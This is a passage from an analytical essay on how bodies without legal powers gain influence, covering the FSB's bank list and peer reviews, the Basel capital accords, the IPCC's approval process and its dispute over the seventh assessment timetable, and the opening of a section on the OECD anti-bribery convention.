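| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
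| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Seven, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Sixteen, including Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and MUFG |

Only two banks changed buckets. BNP Paribas moved up from the second to the third, and MUFG of Japan moved down from the second to the first. Changes in complexity affected the scores more than changes in any other category.

The Board cannot make any of these banks raise capital. National regulators do that under national law, and they can limit a bank's dividends and bonuses if it falls short. ICBC, China's largest bank, entered the third bucket in 2025, which raises its extra capital requirement in China from 1.5% to 2.0%. A bank's score depends partly on how much business its foreign rivals do, and a regulator working alone would be unlikely to choose such a formula. This is fairly good evidence that the list changed what regulators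 do rather than just describing it.

The list constrains some countries much less. When the Federal Reserve wrote its own rule in 2015, it added a second calculation that generally produces a higher requirement for the big American banks, so the international figure often doesn't determine their requirement.

The Board began a similar list of systemically important insurers in 2013, but its listing could not replace a designation under national law. The list included the American company MetLife, which American authorities also designated under their own law. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal court threw out the American designation. The Board dropped its yearly list in 2022.

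### Dependence on the members

Critics can point out that the Board's secretariat has only a few dozen people, some of them on loan from members, while the IMF has around 3,000. The Board also cannot impose sanctions, and any member can block a decision. The usual reply is that it does not need a large staff or strong formal powers, because the officials who agree to its recommendations run the central banks and regulators that can carry them out, and because the G20 leaders support them. Randal Quarles, a former chair of the Board, makes a version of this argument in the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025). He writes that the Board respects members' independence "in deciding when and how to implement" its recommendations, but expects them to follow through on what they all agreed to.

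The reply fits the bank list well, since bank supervisors already had most of the powers they needed. It is weaker where a reform requires new laws or public money. Since 2011 the Board has asked its members to ensure that a large bank can fail without a taxpayer bailout. This usually requires a public backstop, a temporary source of cash that keeps the bank running while authorities restructure it or wind it down. Switzerland had no such backstop in ordinary law when Credit Suisse, a bank on the Board's list, ran short of cash in March 2023, so the government had to create one by emergency decree within days.

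The Board then conducted a peer review of backstops. It published the scope in advance, invited outside comments until the end of March 2026, and released the results that October. The Chinese business outlet Caixin (财新网) reported in *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制 多地获“重大不合规”评级* (2026) that only the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Hong Kong, out of 19 jurisdictions, fully met the standard. China's deposit insurance fund and its financial stability fund were both below their target sizes, and the central bank had not finished setting up a way to lend to the deposit insurance fund. The European Union also got a failing grade, according to *Q&A* (Wood, 2026), an interview with the Board's secretary general, John Schindler.

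Under the charter, the plenary adopts reports by consensus, so China or the EU authorities could presumably have objected to this one. Losing governments in the GATT often used the same kind of rule to block reports. The difference is probably that governments can ignore a bad grade from the Board, which has no legal consequences, while an adopted GATT report could lead to retaliation.

The gap between agreement and action is similar for crypto-assets. The Board's October 2025 peer review found that 11 of 28 jurisdictions had finished a framework for the risks to financial stability, according to Payment Expert's *FSB warns ‘global’ crypto oversight is still local — and arbitrage-ready* (2025). Another eight were consulting on one or completing it, three had partial rules, and six were at an early stage. The Board's crypto recommendations were only about two years old, so the result is poorer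 evidence of its weakness than the backstop grades are.

By then the G20 had begun to ask whether the Board's monitoring worked. South Africa, which held the group's presidency in 2025, requested a review of fifteen years of efforts to implement reforms, and the Board appointed Quarles to lead it. Although he was a former chair and the four officials who assisted him were all current members of the plenary, their interim report of October 2025 was critical. They found that the reforms of privately traded derivatives were largely complete and that banks had made good progress on pay practices. However, the latest Basel capital rules were still incomplete after nearly two decades, and rules for investment funds were uneven. Quarles described "a concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years".

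By design, the interim report left the causes of the slowdown for later. Fading political attention is a plausible cause. If the Board's authority comes from the G20, it should weaken as leaders turn to other things and memories of 2008 fade. But part of the slowdown may come from members finishing many of the easier reforms first, which leaves the ones that need legislation, money or a fight with a powerful industry.

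In its annual report for 2025, the FSB (2026) promised to look for the root causes and made better monitoring a priority. The review's second report, released in October 2026, examines how the Board develops its policies and whether a different process could improve implementation, according to the FSB's *Reports to the G20*. Around the same time, the Board began consulting on principles for members reviewing their own financial rules, to keep those rules effective and efficient.

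## How voluntary bank-capital standards came to bind

Banks on the Financial Stability Board's list must hold extra capital on top of a minimum set by an older and narrower group, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The Committee has no treaty either, and its standards are not legally binding. Yet Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* reports that more than 100 countries adopted the Committee's first capital rule, most without any say in writing it.

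### A committee without legal force

In June 1974 West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, which had lost heavily on currency trades. Other banks had already paid it German marks that day and were still waiting for dollars in New York, so the failure hurt banks in several countries within hours. At the end of the year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a set of rich countries, created a standing committee of bank supervisors, now called the Basel Committee. By its own account, it first met in February 1975. Its first important paper, the 1975 Concordat, divided supervision of a bank's foreign branches between authorities at home and abroad. The committee did not agree on a common capital rule until 1988.

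The Basel Committee now has 45 members, all central banks and supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions. According to its *Charter*, its decisions "do not have legal force". It decides by consensus, and members promise to put its standards into domestic rules by agreed deadlines and to let one another review the result. The BIS provides the secretariat, staffed mostly by supervisors on temporary loan from members. On the scale applied to the ferry ministers, the Committee would score 0 for obligation, but its capital rules are detailed enough to score 2 for precision.

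### The 8% rule

Under the 1988 accord, now usually called Basel I, an international bank must hold enough loss-absorbing capital to satisfy this condition:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

A safe asset has a low weight, so the bank needs little or no capital against it. The table applies the accord's main weights to an imaginary bank with $100 million in assets and $4 million in capital.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
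|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of rich-country governments | $20 million | 0% | $0 |
| Loans to banks in those countries | $10 million | 20% | $2 million |
| Home mortgages | $40 million | 50% | $20 million |
| Loans to companies | $30 million | 100% | $30 million |
| Total | $100 million | | $52 million |

The ratio is 4 ÷ 52, or 7.7%, so the bank falls short. It could raise another $160,000 from shareholders, which would bring its capital to 8% of $52 million. It could also sell $5 million of company loans and buy government bonds with the money. Its risk-weighted assets would then fall to $47 million, and its ratio would rise to 8.5% without new capital.

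The weights are crude. As Oatley points out, a loan to a top-rated corporation counts the same as a loan to a heavily indebted start-up, which pays more interest. The imaginary bank could replace its remaining company loans with loans to such start-ups and still report 8.5%.

### How Japan came to accept it

Capital is expensive, which makes it hard for one country to raise its requirement alone. *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein 1989) compares two banks that each hold $100 in assets. One has $5 in capital and the other has $2.50, and the shareholders of both want a 50% return. The first bank must earn $2.50 on its assets and the second only $1.25, so the second can charge its customers less.

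According to Oatley, the nine largest commercial banks in the United States had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which became unable to service the debt in the 1980s. The IMF needed more money to help the debtor countries. Congress agreed to contribute $8.4 billion, but in return it wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks protested that they were already losing business to foreign competitors, especially Japanese banks, so Congress tied the higher requirement to an international agreement.

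On January 8, 1987, after three months of talks, American regulators and the Bank of England announced a deal of their own. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) presents it as a response to "growing demands from banks with international activities" for more similar rules. The Bank of England and Federal Reserve's joint text, *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987), gives its main aim as convergence "among countries with major banking centres", so the regulators plainly had other countries in mind.

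Few large banks could do without access to New York or London. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, reports that by some accounts Japan, Germany and France accepted the Anglo-American design, with minor changes, because they worried that their banks might otherwise fail to meet the rules in those two centers. The G10 supervisors published a common proposal in December 1987. The G10 central bank governors approved it in July 1988 and gave banks until the end of 1992 to comply.

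Scholars disagree about whether the deal served a shared interest. Kapstein treats it mainly as the solution to a shared problem. He argues that regulators agreed on the dangers of international banking, but each country also wanted competitive banks, and American and British leadership was needed to overcome this conflict. In *Redistributive Cooperation*, Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue that there was no joint gain. In their account, American policymakers solved a political problem at home by shifting income from Japanese commercial banks to American ones. Japan agreed only after the United States used its market power to remove the option of keeping the old rules. American and European trade officials planned a similar move four years later, when they decided to leave the old GATT.

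Simmons also doubts that the deal was cooperative, but she thinks much of the pressure to comply came from markets. Thin capital is an advantage in Kapstein's example, but Simmons argues that it stops being one once the dominant financial center adopts a clear standard. Banks lend each other enormous sums without knowing much about each other's loans, so a bank from a country below the standard looks like a risky partner. She quotes Bernard Fraser, then governor of Australia's central bank, who said such banks risked "being perceived as somewhat inferior institutions".

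Oatley and Nabors probably best explain why the United States wanted an international rule, and Simmons why countries outside the talks copied it. The rule's later spread does not show that everyone gained, because a country may adopt a standard it wishes did not exist if staying out would be worse. But it also seems doubtful that the rule simply benefited the United States at Japan's expense, at least in the first years. The final accord let banks count 45% of the unrealized gains on their shareholdings as capital, which was worth a lot to Japanese banks while Tokyo share prices were rising.

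### From an agreement to a rule

A Basel standard passes through several hands on its way to a bank, and different people can stop or weaken it at each step.

| Link | Who acts | Where it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Supervisors, by consensus; a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision endorses major decisions | Any member can block a text, so hard disputes may end in weak compromises |
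| Domestic law | In the US, regulators issue rules; in the EU, the European Parliament and member governments pass laws | Banks, other businesses and legislators delay or rewrite the standard |
| Market access | Foreign regulators, investors and other banks | The largest markets have little to fear from outsiders |
| Outside assessment | IMF and World Bank staff | They can criticize but not punish |
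| The Committee's grades | Officials from other members | They grade written rules, and a bad grade carries no formal penalty |

Banks have a legal duty to meet a capital standard only under domestic law. Once the standard is in national rules, a supervisor can restrict or close a bank that breaks them, so the standard's origin as a recommendation matters little to the bank.

Market-access pressure acts on governments through their banks. A bank that wants a branch in New York or London needs permission from the authorities there, and it needs other banks to lend to it. Both are harder to get if its home country has weak rules, so the bank has a reason to want stricter ones. Some of this pressure reaches even countries with few international banks. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) finds that regulators and large banks in poorer countries want a better reputation with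 foreign investors and regulators, while politicians and banks hope to attract foreign capital. Walter, in *The political economy of post crisis regulatory response*, notes that several countries require more than the Basel minimum, which is puzzling if governments mainly compete to lower their banks' costs.

This pressure is probably much stronger on the headline number than on the definitions behind it. An outsider can easily see whether a bank reports 8%, but would need a lot of time and expertise to work out how the bank calculated that figure.

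For most of its history, the Committee did not check its members' rules itself. Das and Byres (2024), the latter a former secretary general of the Committee, write in *Basel Committee at 50* that it left implementation to each member and assessment to the IMF and the World Bank. Verdier (2013), in *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, adds that the Committee was reluctant even to write general standards for judging supervisors, and did so only under pressure from the IMF. The resulting Core Principles of 1997 cover matters such as supervisors' powers and how early they intervene. IMF and World Bank staff use them in the country assessments that the Financial Stability Board's reviewers also draw on.

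In 2012 the Basel Committee began to grade its members through the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP). The Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes the current procedure. The country under review first assesses itself. Officials from other members then compare its rules with the Basel text line by line and estimate how much each deviation matters, using data from banks that normally hold at least 60% of the relevant assets. A second team reviews the draft report, and the whole Committee approves it. The country has until about three months before the grade is published to correct faults in its rules.

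The four grades are compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant and non-compliant. According to *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* (2023), a country with a bad grade can lose credibility in later negotiations, investors may take its deviation from the standards as a sign that its banks are weak, and foreign regulators may impose extra requirements on those banks. The Basel Committee reports that many jurisdictions improved their rules during the first round of reviews, between 2012 and 2016. This is fairly good evidence that the grades have some effect, although members may have mainly fixed the easy faults.

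### Who complied

In September 1993 the Committee confirmed that G10 banks with substantial international business met the minimum set by the 1988 rule, and Simmons notes that many were far above it. Some would probably have raised capital anyway after their losses in Latin America. Verdier considers the accord a major exception. He argues that regulators, the financial industry and the great powers can each defeat an international standard, and that strict rules get past the industry only after a crisis. In his account, the industry recovers its influence as the crisis recedes, and the rules weaken.

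The accords that followed were harder to implement, including in the two jurisdictions that had done the most to shape them. *The Politics of State Compliance with International 'Soft Law' in Finance* (Quaglia, 2019) explains this in two stages. Supervisors first negotiate in Basel, where elected politicians pay little attention and large international banks have the expertise and access to influence the text. Jurisdictions then write the standard into their own law, and at this stage smaller banks that had little influence in Basel join with other businesses and legislators to delay or change it.

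Basel II, agreed in June 2004, let large banks use their own models to calculate risk weights. American regulators planned to apply it to about a dozen big banks and leave about 7,000 others under the old rules. A 2005 study estimated that the big banks' capital requirements would fall by about 15% on average, and by more than 26% at half of them. Community banks complained to Congress that this would favor their largest rivals, and the federal deposit insurer worried about safety. Regulators issued the final rules in December 2007, after the agreed deadline and with limits on how far capital could fall. In practice, Basel II was not in force in the United States before the financial crisis. The EU, where the new rules had a smaller and more even effect, had adopted them in June 2006. American non-compliance was probably lucky, because it kept the largest commercial banks from cutting their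 capital just before the crisis.

Basel III, the response to the crisis, came in December 2010, and this time the EU departed from the text. German savings banks, French banking groups and their allies in business associations won changes in Brussels that they had failed to get in Basel. EU law gave loans to small and medium-sized firms a lower risk weight, let mutual and cooperative banks count more as capital, and let banking groups that own insurers count some capital twice. A British Treasury minister said, "We are not implementing the Basel agreement". In the United States, more than fifty senators wrote to regulators on behalf of community banks, and the banks won some relief. In December 2014 the Committee graded the United States "largely compliant" and the EU "materially non-compliant". The relief for community banks probably had little effect on the US grade, because the accord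 covers only internationally active banks.

The EU kept its lower risk weight for small-business loans and later extended it to larger ones. Quaglia's two cases are the jurisdictions with the least to fear from foreign regulators and investors, so they probably understate how strongly the standards bind smaller financial centers.

The Committee finished Basel III in 2017 with new ways of calculating risk and an "output floor", which limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. Members were due to start applying the final package on January 1, 2023, a year later than first planned because of the pandemic. The Committee reports that three quarters of them had published all of the rules by September 30, 2026, but only 47% had put them fully into effect. The floor and the new credit-risk rules were in force in around 85% of member jurisdictions, and the revised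 market-risk rules, which cover trading losses, in more than 40%. With few exceptions, members have announced that banks must apply the whole package by April 2027.

Competition for business, which had helped to spread the 1988 rule, now slowed adoption. American regulators proposed their version in July 2023, and the largest banks campaigned against it. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced a plan to cut the proposed increase in those banks' capital by about half. The EU twice postponed its market-risk rules, and Britain moved most of its package to 2027, both to avoid handicapping their banks while the American rules were unsettled. Kapstein's example explains this well, but Quaglia's account fits less well because the strongest American resistance came from the biggest banks.

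### Rules made without parliaments

Legislators have complained that the Committee makes important policy without them. The Basel II talks began in June 1999, but Congress and the European Parliament held their first hearings on them only in February 2003. That September the European Parliament endorsed the proposed rules while regretting that they had arisen "without any form of democratic mandate or control". Critics also object to the influence of big banks. The Committee lacked the expertise to design Basel II alone and relied on these banks for technical help, and the banks wanted to use their own models.

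Defenders of the Basel standards usually argue that a standard has no force until a country adopts it through its own procedures, so legislators and regulators can still refuse or amend it. The Basel Committee must also consult the public on every new standard, normally for 90 days. In 2009 it admitted more countries, including large developing economies.

This defense of the standards works fairly well in the EU and the United States, where politicians and small banks changed them substantially. It is much weaker for a poor country outside the Committee whose banks need foreign lenders. It is also awkward for the Committee, because countries that exercise domestic control often depart from what its members agreed. In 2016 the European Parliament asked for a larger role before international negotiations rather than after them. Earlier involvement might reduce later rewriting but would probably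 make agreement in Basel harder to reach.

### Compliance on paper

A bank can meet the capital ratio without becoming safer. Under Basel I, banks packaged good loans into securities and moved them off their balance sheets. This lowered the capital they had to hold but left them with the weaker loans. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the securities used for this came to more than 25% of total assets at the ten largest American banks. Later, when banks could use their own models, the Committee's studies found what its history calls "a worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated risk-weighted assets.

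RCAP would miss much of this. Its reviewers examine the written rules, and the handbook expressly leaves out how well supervisors enforce them. Defenders can reply that IMF and World Bank staff look at supervision in practice, and that the output floor should limit the gains from optimistic models. The Committee can also compare how individual banks calculate their ratios, but it says it cannot do this for the new risk rules until members finish putting them into effect. It does not expect to publish grades for the American and EU versions of those rules until the second quarter of 2029, more than six years after the agreed start date.

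## How the IPCC gained authority without gaining powers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research on climate change, and its mandate keeps it from recommending policies. Unlike Basel standards, its reports rarely contain numbers that a regulator can copy into law. On the scale applied to the ferry ministers, the panel would have scored 0 for obligation, monitoring and consequences when it first met in 1988, and it would score the same today. Yet two climate treaties require governments to use its methods, and judges have relied on its findings when ordering a government to cut emissions.

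### Why governments wanted seats

In 1985 scientists meeting at Villach, Austria, agreed that the first half of the 21st century would bring the largest rise in global temperature in human history. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), had just succeeded with a convention on the ozone layer and wanted one for the climate. He wrote to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, to urge action.

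*Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) reconstructs how the US government handled the letter. The Department of Energy objected to basing a convention on the Villach report because it was "not prepared by government officials". It also had its own assessment under way, which competed with the international one for many of the same scientists. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive policies. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a convention but wanted governments to first join in an assessment and settle the disputed scientific points.

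All of them could accept an "intergovernmental mechanism" for assessing the science. It gave the Energy Department its official experts and the White House more time, and it made a later convention more feasible. The United States also did not want Tolba to run climate talks the way he had run the ozone talks, so it proposed that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) sponsor the panel jointly with UNEP. The WMO's executive council asked for such a mechanism in June 1987, a year before the American heat wave that is often credited with prompting the panel's creation.

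Scientists already had their own body, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which UNEP, the WMO and an international council of scientific unions had set up in 1986. It had six members and no duty to report to any government. One member, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". Workshops held in its name proposed maximum rates of warming and sea-level rise. Agrawala objects that deciding how much warming is tolerable is a value judgment, which scientists were not qualified to make for everyone else. The group last met in 1990, by which time Bolin had become the first chair of the IPCC.

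According to literature notes published by Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, governments created the IPCC to "reassert governmental control" over the science. This describes the Energy Department and the White House fairly well, but the agencies that wanted a convention had a different reason to involve governments. Limiting emissions would affect whole economies, and the Villach scientists came mostly from rich countries and spoke only for themselves. Agrawala doubts that their advice alone could have led to a treaty. The advisory group's failure is some evidence for this, although a group with a budget might have done better.

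### The first report and the climate convention

The panel's first report, published in 1990, projected that without new policies, global temperature would rise faster over the next century than at any time in the past 10,000 years. Two years later, governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired most of the negotiations, told Agrawala that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC. He believed that taking part in the panel had taught many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. Ripert was not neutral, since he had chaired one of the panel's committees, but his explanation is specific and plausible.

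In those years the panel also worked on policy. One of its working groups drafted possible elements of a convention, which gave the negotiators a starting point. Brazil and Mexico distrusted a body in which few developing countries took part, and they pressed for the UN General Assembly to take over the talks. The Assembly did so in 1990, and the panel kept only its assessment work.

The IPCC's reports are now supposed to be "policy relevant but not policy prescriptive", in the words of the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), which covers the panel's closed meetings. The panel does not do its own research or monitor the climate. It may calculate how far emissions would have to fall to keep warming below 2°C, but it may not urge governments to choose that limit, nor may it decide which of them should cut the most. Losing its part in the treaty talks probably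 helped the panel, because governments could then accept its findings without conceding anything about who should pay.

The panel also worked to bring in the countries that had distrusted it. The number of countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, rose from 14 at the first session to 98 in 1995. According to Agrawala, almost half of the yearly spending from the panel's trust fund went on travel for experts from developing countries.

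### From an outline to an approved summary

For the first report, each of the panel's three working groups decided how to review its own drafts. The group on physical science used a review similar to a journal's, while the group on policy responses, full of lawyers and negotiators, had no review requirement. Then lobbyists for the American coal and oil industries began to search the reports for weaknesses. In June 1993 the panel adopted common rules, with two rounds of outside review and line-by-line government approval of every summary for policymakers.

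The IPCC's 2021 physical science report took about four years to prepare. Experts met in 2017 to draft an outline, which governments approved that September. Governments and observer organizations nominated authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by governments chose the writing team of 234 people, none of whom the panel paid. Experts reviewed the first draft in 2019, experts and governments reviewed the second in 2020, and governments commented again in 2021. Reviewers sent more than 78,000 comments, and the authors had to respond to each.

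Delegates and authors then spent two weeks going through the summary sentence by sentence, online because of the pandemic. Approval requires positive consensus, so any one government can hold up a sentence. Delegates may ask for clearer wording, more caution or a different emphasis, but the authors can refuse changes that the underlying chapters do not support. Governments accept those chapters as a whole, without editing them.

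Governments have the most influence at the beginning and end of an IPCC assessment. They agree on the scope of a report, elect its scientific leaders and nominate authors, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Climate Change Assessments*. *Origin and Design* treats this direct influence as a possible threat to the panel's scientific standing. Outsiders can also try to influence the middle stages. During the second assessment, American industry groups submitted identical comments as individual experts, through private organizations and as part of the official US review, which made a minority view look more common than it was.

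### One word in Madrid

In November 1995 delegates met in Madrid to approve the summary of the second physical science report. By participants' later accounts, the draft said the evidence suggested an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a strong statement, and delegates tried one adjective after another until Bolin proposed "discernible". The approved sentence reads, "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

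Delegates replaced "appreciable" with "discernible", which dropped the claim that the influence was big enough to matter and kept the claim that it was big enough to detect. The weaker word was arguably better too, since the studies of the time were mostly about detection. Oil exporters had also now agreed to it. The chief American negotiator, Tim Wirth, cited the finding when he argued that governments should "put the science behind us" and accept a binding treaty, which they negotiated at Kyoto in 1997.

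Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to call the text biased, since it has agreed to every sentence, but it also lets governments make the text vaguer before they agree. The process works best for physical science, where the authors can point to measurements, and less well when a sentence touches on who should do what. In 2014 governments removed roughly three quarters of the draft summary's text on international cooperation, according to Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter behind it. The material stayed in the full report, but few ministers read the full report. Agrawala had suggested letting a large majority approve a summary, so that one or two governments could not hold it up, but the panel has kept its consensus rule.

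The Madrid sentence also led to a fight over procedure. After the meeting, Ben Santer, the American scientist in charge of the chapter on human influence, revised the chapter in response to reviewers and to the discussion in Madrid. In the *Wall Street Journal* in June 1996, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the chapter's authors of corrupting the review process, because the changes removed several statements of doubt after governments had accepted the report. Santer and his colleagues replied that the rules allowed such revisions and that the chapter still discussed uncertainty at length. They were right about the rules, and later evidence supported a stronger conclusion than the chapter's. The IPCC's 2021 report calls human influence on warming "unequivocal".

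But Seitz had found a real gap, since nobody outside a writing team had the power to check how the team handled comments. Agrawala considered this potentially the most serious flaw in the system, and he gave an example that did not involve climate skeptics. A chapter on the social costs of climate change had valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. In July 1995, governments refused to approve that working group's report, the first time they had rejected one. For its third assessment, the panel appointed review editors, who check that authors handle comments properly.

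### The glacier error

The panel's 2007 report on climate impacts said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Glaciers of that size cannot melt so quickly. The 2007 report took the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article, and kept it despite reviewers' doubts. The claim was in a chapter on Asia and not in the summary, so delegates had never debated it. Line-by-line approval may weaken a text, but it also means that many sceptical people read it.

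The panel expressed regret in January 2010, two months after hackers released climate scientists' private emails. The UN secretary-general and the panel's chair then asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. In August, the council concluded that the process had been successful overall but that the management was too weak for such a large and closely watched operation. It recommended an executive committee that could act between sessions, a policy on conflicts of interest, stronger review editors, clearer labels on sources from outside scientific journals and a faster way to correct mistakes.

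Over the next two years the panel adopted much of this, including the executive committee, the conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for handling alleged errors. The reforms made the panel's rules more precise and its management more permanent, but gave it no new power over governments. Some governments now resent the stronger management. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, India complained at the March 2026 session that the executive committee had disregarded its proposals.

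### The 1.5°C report

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, a limit that small island states had fought for. Little research existed on the lower limit, so the Paris conference also invited the IPCC to write a special report on it. The report's summary, which governments approved in October 2018, found that paths holding warming to about 1.5°C required carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and to reach net zero around 2050.

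Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would not let the climate conference in Katowice "welcome" the report, even though all four belonged to the panel that had just approved it. They objected to the verb but did not dispute the figures, and in 2021 the climate conference in Glasgow adopted by consensus a decision that repeated both the 45% cut and net zero around mid-century.

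### What the authority amounts to

The IPCC comes closest to making rules when it publishes manuals for counting emissions, which grew out of a joint project with the OECD. The 1992 climate convention already required countries to use comparable methods. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement specified methods accepted by the IPCC and agreed to by the parties. When a government estimates the methane from its cattle, it follows the panel's manual because a treaty requires it. The panel's own documents remain recommendations.

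Courts have used the assessments too. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The figure came from a range of 25% to 40% for developed countries in the panel's 2007 report on mitigation. The range appears in the full report and its technical summary, but not in the summary that governments approved line by line. In 2025 the International Court of Justice, in an advisory opinion on states' climate duties, treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science. Both courts found the legal duty in other sources and used the panel's facts and numbers to work out what it required.

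Negotiators probably rely on the panel more than they did in 1997, when Agrawala judged its influence "largely symbolic". He meant that it had started and sustained concern about the climate but had done much less to shape governments' responses. Its manuals for counting emissions were the main exception at the time. The Glasgow decision suggests that the panel's numbers now shape the texts governments agree on, though this falls short of shaping their actions.

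Public trust is harder to judge, because most people know the panel only through the news, if at all. In the United States, surveys showed that trust in climate scientists fell between 2008 and 2010, mainly among conservatives. After the 2026 climate talks, President Donald Trump claimed that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science. Yandell (2026), in *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’*, found that none of this had happened, and that he was most likely distorting a new set of emissions scenarios that other scientists had proposed. Even this attack depended on the UN group having enough authority for its retraction to matter.

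The IPCC's effect on emissions looks small. The world now emits over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels each year than it did when the panel's first report came out. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *UN Climate Change Conference* (2025), most governments submitted their latest national climate plans late, and the plans together fall short of the Paris goals. Emissions might have grown faster without the panel, and nobody gave it the job of cutting them. But there is much better evidence that it changed how governments count emissions than that it changed how much they emit.

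### Deadlock over the seventh assessment

Since early 2024, governments have failed at six sessions in a row to agree when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) describes how once-routine questions became contested. The dispute is about the global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that next concludes at the climate conference in late 2028.

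Small island states and many developed countries want all three reports out by then. *Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in ‘profound disappointment’* (Keating, McSweeney and Tandon, 2026) lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation afterwards. The Jakarta Post's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026) adds China to those arguing for 2029, which they say would let authors include more research from developing countries. In December 2025, a government source from a developed country complained that some of the arguments were "quite obviously quibbling".

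Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four schedules left on the table in October.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

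The case for a slower pace has some merit. The panel chose its authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years, and small governments have trouble reviewing several long drafts in a row. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even the fastest schedules would get only the physical science report out in time for it. On those schedules the other two reports could still inform ministers at the end of the year, but under the third option they would miss the stocktake altogether. Governments have spent almost three years fighting over publication dates, which suggests they think the reports are used.

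Positive consensus favors governments that prefer delay. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments set the dates before the end of 2026. At an online session from December 1 to 3, governments postponed the decision again. The countries that wanted later dates have probably got them, even though the panel did not adopt their schedule.

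In January 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies, as far as the law allows, to stop taking part in and funding 66 international organizations, including the IPCC. Because the panel has no founding treaty and is open to any member of the UN or the WMO, withdrawing in practice means no longer attending meetings, contributing money or nominating authors. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin still counted 195 member countries in March, and Kate Calvin, an American scientist, was still co-chairing the working group on mitigation.

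The clearest effect of the withdrawal so far is financial. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported in March that it had put the budget under significant pressure. The panel depends on voluntary contributions and was already spending more than it received. At the rates of early 2026, its trust fund would run out by 2028, when the work of approving the reports should be heaviest.

The dispute over dates then nearly stopped the panel from spending its money. Some governments rejected budget proposals that seemed to favor one timetable, and without an agreed budget the secretariat is not allowed to pay for meetings or everyday work, even if it has the money. Keating and McSweeney (2026) report in *How the IPCC narrowly avoided a financial ‘precipice’* that governments settled on a partial budget for 2027 in December, which Skea called a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned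 beforehand that unreliable electricity and internet would make an online session hard to join. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part.

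## How a recommendation and peer review led to a binding convention on foreign bribery

About three and a half years after their first recommendation on foreign bribery, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted a convention that legally requires them to make bribing foreign officials a crime. They also gave up the power to hold up reports on how well each of them punishes companies for such bribery, whereas any government on the IPCC can hold up a report it dislikes. The OECD has had a treaty and a secretariat from the start, but its working group on bribery began with commitments about as weak as those of the ferry ministers.

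### A law that only one country had

The Watergate investigations of the 1970s revealed that American companies had contributed illegally to President Nixon's campaign and that some had also paid foreign officials. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, offered an amnesty to companies that came forward, more than 400 did. The aircraft maker Lockheed had paid out over $100 million, including money to Prince Bernhard of the Netherlands and the Japanese prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka. *Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster, 2017) shows that the senators who led the response worried mostly about the Cold War, because bribes had helped bring down friendly governments and seemed to confirm what communists said about capitalism.

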